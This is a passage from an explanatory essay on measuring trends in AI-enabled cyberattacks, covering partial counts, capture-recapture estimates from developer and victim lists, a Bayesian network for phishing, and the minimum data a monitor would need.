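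The published count can also rise when the number of attacks does not. If attacks stay at 1,000 but the developer learns to detect all the visible ones, its count doubles to 200.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI incidents in general. Raw counts mix together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI and how often that use causes harm. But the paper points out that stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods using the same method. In the example, a developer whose three shares never changed would publish 10% of all attacks each year, so its count would double when attacks doubled.

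A count can show a rise in attacks even when the shares change, because no share can exceed 100%. If a developer detected half of the visible attacks in the first year, better detection alone can at most double its count. If the count triples and the other two shares stay the same, attacks must have risen by at least half. This reasoning doesn't work for a falling count, because a share can drop almost to zero. It also helps little if the source started with 1% of attacks, since its count could then grow a hundredfold with no increase in attacks.

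### Ten counts of the same kinds of attack

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding, offer a test of partial counts because many organizations have recorded them for years. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compared ten data sets from universities and companies, covering 2019 to mid-2023.

For floods sent straight at the target, four of the five sources showed an upward trend over the whole period, and the fifth, from Akamai, showed a slight decline. For floods bounced off other people's servers, all five sources showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021, but their trends differed afterwards. In 2023, two honeypot networks that used the same basic method showed opposite trends.

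Differences in coverage probably explain much of this. Akamai's data included only traffic that passed through its network, for customers able to reroute it there. An internet exchange counted attacks only when its customers had asked it to discard the traffic. The rise and fall in 2020 and 2021 is more convincing than any single line on these charts because sources with different gaps in coverage all recorded it.

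These sources at least agreed on the kinds of attack they were counting. Counts from organizations that also disagreed about what makes an attack AI-enabled would probably differ even more.

### Estimating unseen attacks from two lists

Analysts can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the whole population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large software projects.

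For AI-enabled attacks, the formula would be:

estimated total = cases in developers' logs × cases found by victims / cases on both lists

Suppose developers find 200 attacks in their logs, investigators working for victims find 150, and 30 are on both lists. The developers found 30 of the investigators' 150 cases, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all attacks, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different attacks, so about 680 are on neither.

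This could reveal a trend that the logs alone would not show. If attacks double to 2,000 the next year while the developers' coverage halves, the logs again contain 200 attacks. Victims still recognize 15% of attacks, which is now 300, and 30 of those again appear in the logs. The estimate is 200 × 300 / 30 = 2,000, which is correct. The method can also count attacks run on private open-weight models, provided victims recognize those as often as any others.

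The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Both lists draw on the same set of attacks, with the same period and the same definition of AI involvement.
- Being on one list doesn't make an attack more or less likely to be on the other.
- Analysts match the cases correctly, and every case is real.

The second assumption is probably false. A careless attacker who uses a hosted model under his own account may also leave files on the victim's server, which makes the attack easier for both the model provider and the victim to recognize. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, of which 200 are in the logs. Victims recognize 60 of those 200 but only 90 of the other 800, which is still 150 in total. The overlap is now 60, so the estimate is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500, half the true number.

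The denial-of-service study found a similar pattern in real data. The security company Netscout confirmed 2 to 6% of the targets on each of four academic lists, but 20% of the targets that were on all four. Hiesgen and colleagues conclude that larger attacks using several methods were more likely to be visible everywhere.

The bias could also make the estimate too high. If developers ban some attackers before they reach a victim, those attacks will be in the logs but not on the victims' list, so the overlap will be too small. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, a 2024 paper on such methods, warns that unequal chances of being recorded can bias the total in arbitrary ways.

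A biased estimate can still show the right trend if the bias stays the same. An estimate that is always half the true number will double when attacks double. But a shift to open-weight models could easily change the bias, because it changes which attackers remain in the logs.

A third list, from honeypots or an intelligence agency, would help. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), a paper on modern slavery estimates, explains that analysts with more than two lists can estimate some of the dependence between them. But adding lists can't fully solve the problem. According to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), lists whose dependence can't be corrected provide no information about the cases missing from all of them. Attackers who run their own models and hide their use of AI well may be missing from every list.

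Even if the method's assumptions held perfectly, an overlap of only 30 cases would leave a lot of room for chance error. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,300, so the method could detect a doubling but not a 10% rise.

### Why matching requires access to cases

Developers could publish a total of 200 cases and victims a total of 150, but nobody could work out from those totals that 30 cases appear in both counts. Finding the overlap requires comparing individual cases, so whoever does it needs access to case-level records from both groups.

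Hiesgen and colleagues could match attacks by date and target address because all their sources recorded both. They gave companies a list of targets, which the companies compared with their private records, returning only the results. AI-enabled attacks are harder to match because the AI developer has records of accounts and prompts, while the victim has records of network addresses and malware. Both need to record some of the same details, such as the stolen credentials and server names that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

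Poor matching also biases the estimate. If analysts miss ten of the 30 real matches, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If they miss more each year because providers delete prompts sooner, attacks will appear to grow when they haven't.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Some of the missing quantities have no lists to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining whatever evidence exists in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. Arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others, and new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the rest.

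The authors, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use such networks to judge when AI makes cyber risks intolerable. Their example is phishing, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its main variables need different kinds of evidence:

| Variable | Evidence that could inform it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How well AI writes | Capability tests; attempts to bypass safeguards | A standard way to turn test scores into probabilities |
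| How credible the email is | Experiments that measure how often people click | Results from real attacks known to involve AI |
| What kind of attacker sends it | Threat intelligence; prices of criminal AI tools; studies of uplift | Representative data on which attackers use AI |
| How often defenses detect it | Tests of email filters and AI detectors | Detection rates for AI-written emails in ordinary companies |
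| How fast defenders adapt | How often companies update their filters and retrain staff | Comparable figures across companies |

Some inputs are fairly good. In one experiment the paper cites, people clicked on 54% of emails from an automated AI system, about the same as for emails by human experts, and on 12% of traditional phishing emails. But the paper finds little or no information on AI-enabled incidents, and this gap matters even in a very simple network.

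At those two click rates, if AI wrote 40% of the phishing emails that reached employees, employees would click on 28.8% of all the phishing emails, and 75% of the clicked emails would be AI-written. If AI wrote only 10%, employees would click on 16.2%, and 33% of the clicked emails would be AI-written. Both results depend heavily on the share written by AI, which nobody has measured well.

The total number of phishing attacks doesn't show what share of them used AI. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry count that rose 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the count doesn't separate emails written with AI from the rest. ChatGPT also came out only in November 2022, almost halfway through that period.

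When data are scarce, one suggested method is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of cases. Suppose experts estimate that AI writes 40% of the emails, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of 20 cases. Investigators then examine 80 emails and find that AI wrote 16 of them. The combined estimate is 24%, much closer to the investigators' 20% than to the experts' 40%. If investigators don't examine new cases each year, however, a rise in the combined estimate would show only that the experts had changed their minds.

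Jackson and colleagues have so far built only small illustrative networks. For tracking a trend, the most practical use of such a network may be to find which missing number would change the result most, so that monitors know what to collect first.

The inputs to larger models can be hard to compare too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collected published attack counts for a related model. One source reported an average of 1,925 attacks per organization each week, while a British government survey found that 43% of businesses had noticed any breach or attack in a year. The first figure probably includes many automatically blocked attempts that the surveyed businesses never noticed, so a model that treated both as counts of "attacks" would give meaningless results.

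### The minimum dataset

Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell from public data whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were getting worse. Verizon's yearly breach reports showed breaches at such firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organizations gave Verizon data. Verizon also didn't know the size of the victim in about 70% of the sector's breaches, and no source separated breaches by AI involvement.

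To do better, a monitor would need at least five things:

| Item | Why it matters | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of AI involvement | New labels would otherwise look like new attacks | Nobody yet; contributors would have to agree on one, perhaps through NIST or MITRE |
| A fixed panel of contributors | A new member adds cases even if attacks stay level | The monitor, once contributors commit for several years |
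| Stated coverage | Readers need to know whether the visible share is shrinking | AI developers for their own services; security vendors for the devices they protect; nobody for private open-weight use |
| Denominators | Sixty AI cases mean more among 400 incidents examined than among 4,000 | Incident responders and vendors for incidents; AI developers for accounts investigated; CERTs for reports received |
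| A record of changes in method | Better detection or new categories can create a false trend | Each contributor's detection and research staff |

The definition should cover how much AI did as well as whether it took part. The Paris Peace Forum distinguishes three levels: assistive use, in which a person directs the work; agentic use, in which the system chains tasks with partial autonomy; and fully autonomous operation. A monitor could count each level separately and add a field for the strength of the evidence. Otherwise a rise in ordinary attacks can easily be mistaken for a rise in AI-enabled ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) avoids this by listing observed trends separately from evidence of AI use. It cites an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations, but its evidence of AI's role in such attacks is much more limited and includes a single data-destroying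 script that a model probably wrote.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows that much of this is feasible. Almost a hundred contributors supply data, which Verizon converts into a common vocabulary with fixed definitions of an incident and a breach. Each edition covers November to October and states its totals, which were more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches in the latest edition. The charts also show uncertainty. The report's main weakness for tracking trends is that its contributors change each year.

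The share of breaches that began with stolen or misused credentials fell to 13%, but Security Point Break (2026) reports that some of the decline came from Verizon moving pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, into a separate category. Readers without a record of this change would overestimate the fall. When a definition changes, contributors should classify one year's cases both ways to show how much of the difference comes from the new definition.

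Contributors to a project such as the Paris Peace Forum's AI-Cyber Threat Index could easily supply some of these items. Each company already knows how many AI-enabled attacks it found and how many it published, so it could immediately disclose the share it published. Coverage is much harder to report because companies can't count the attacks they don't detect.
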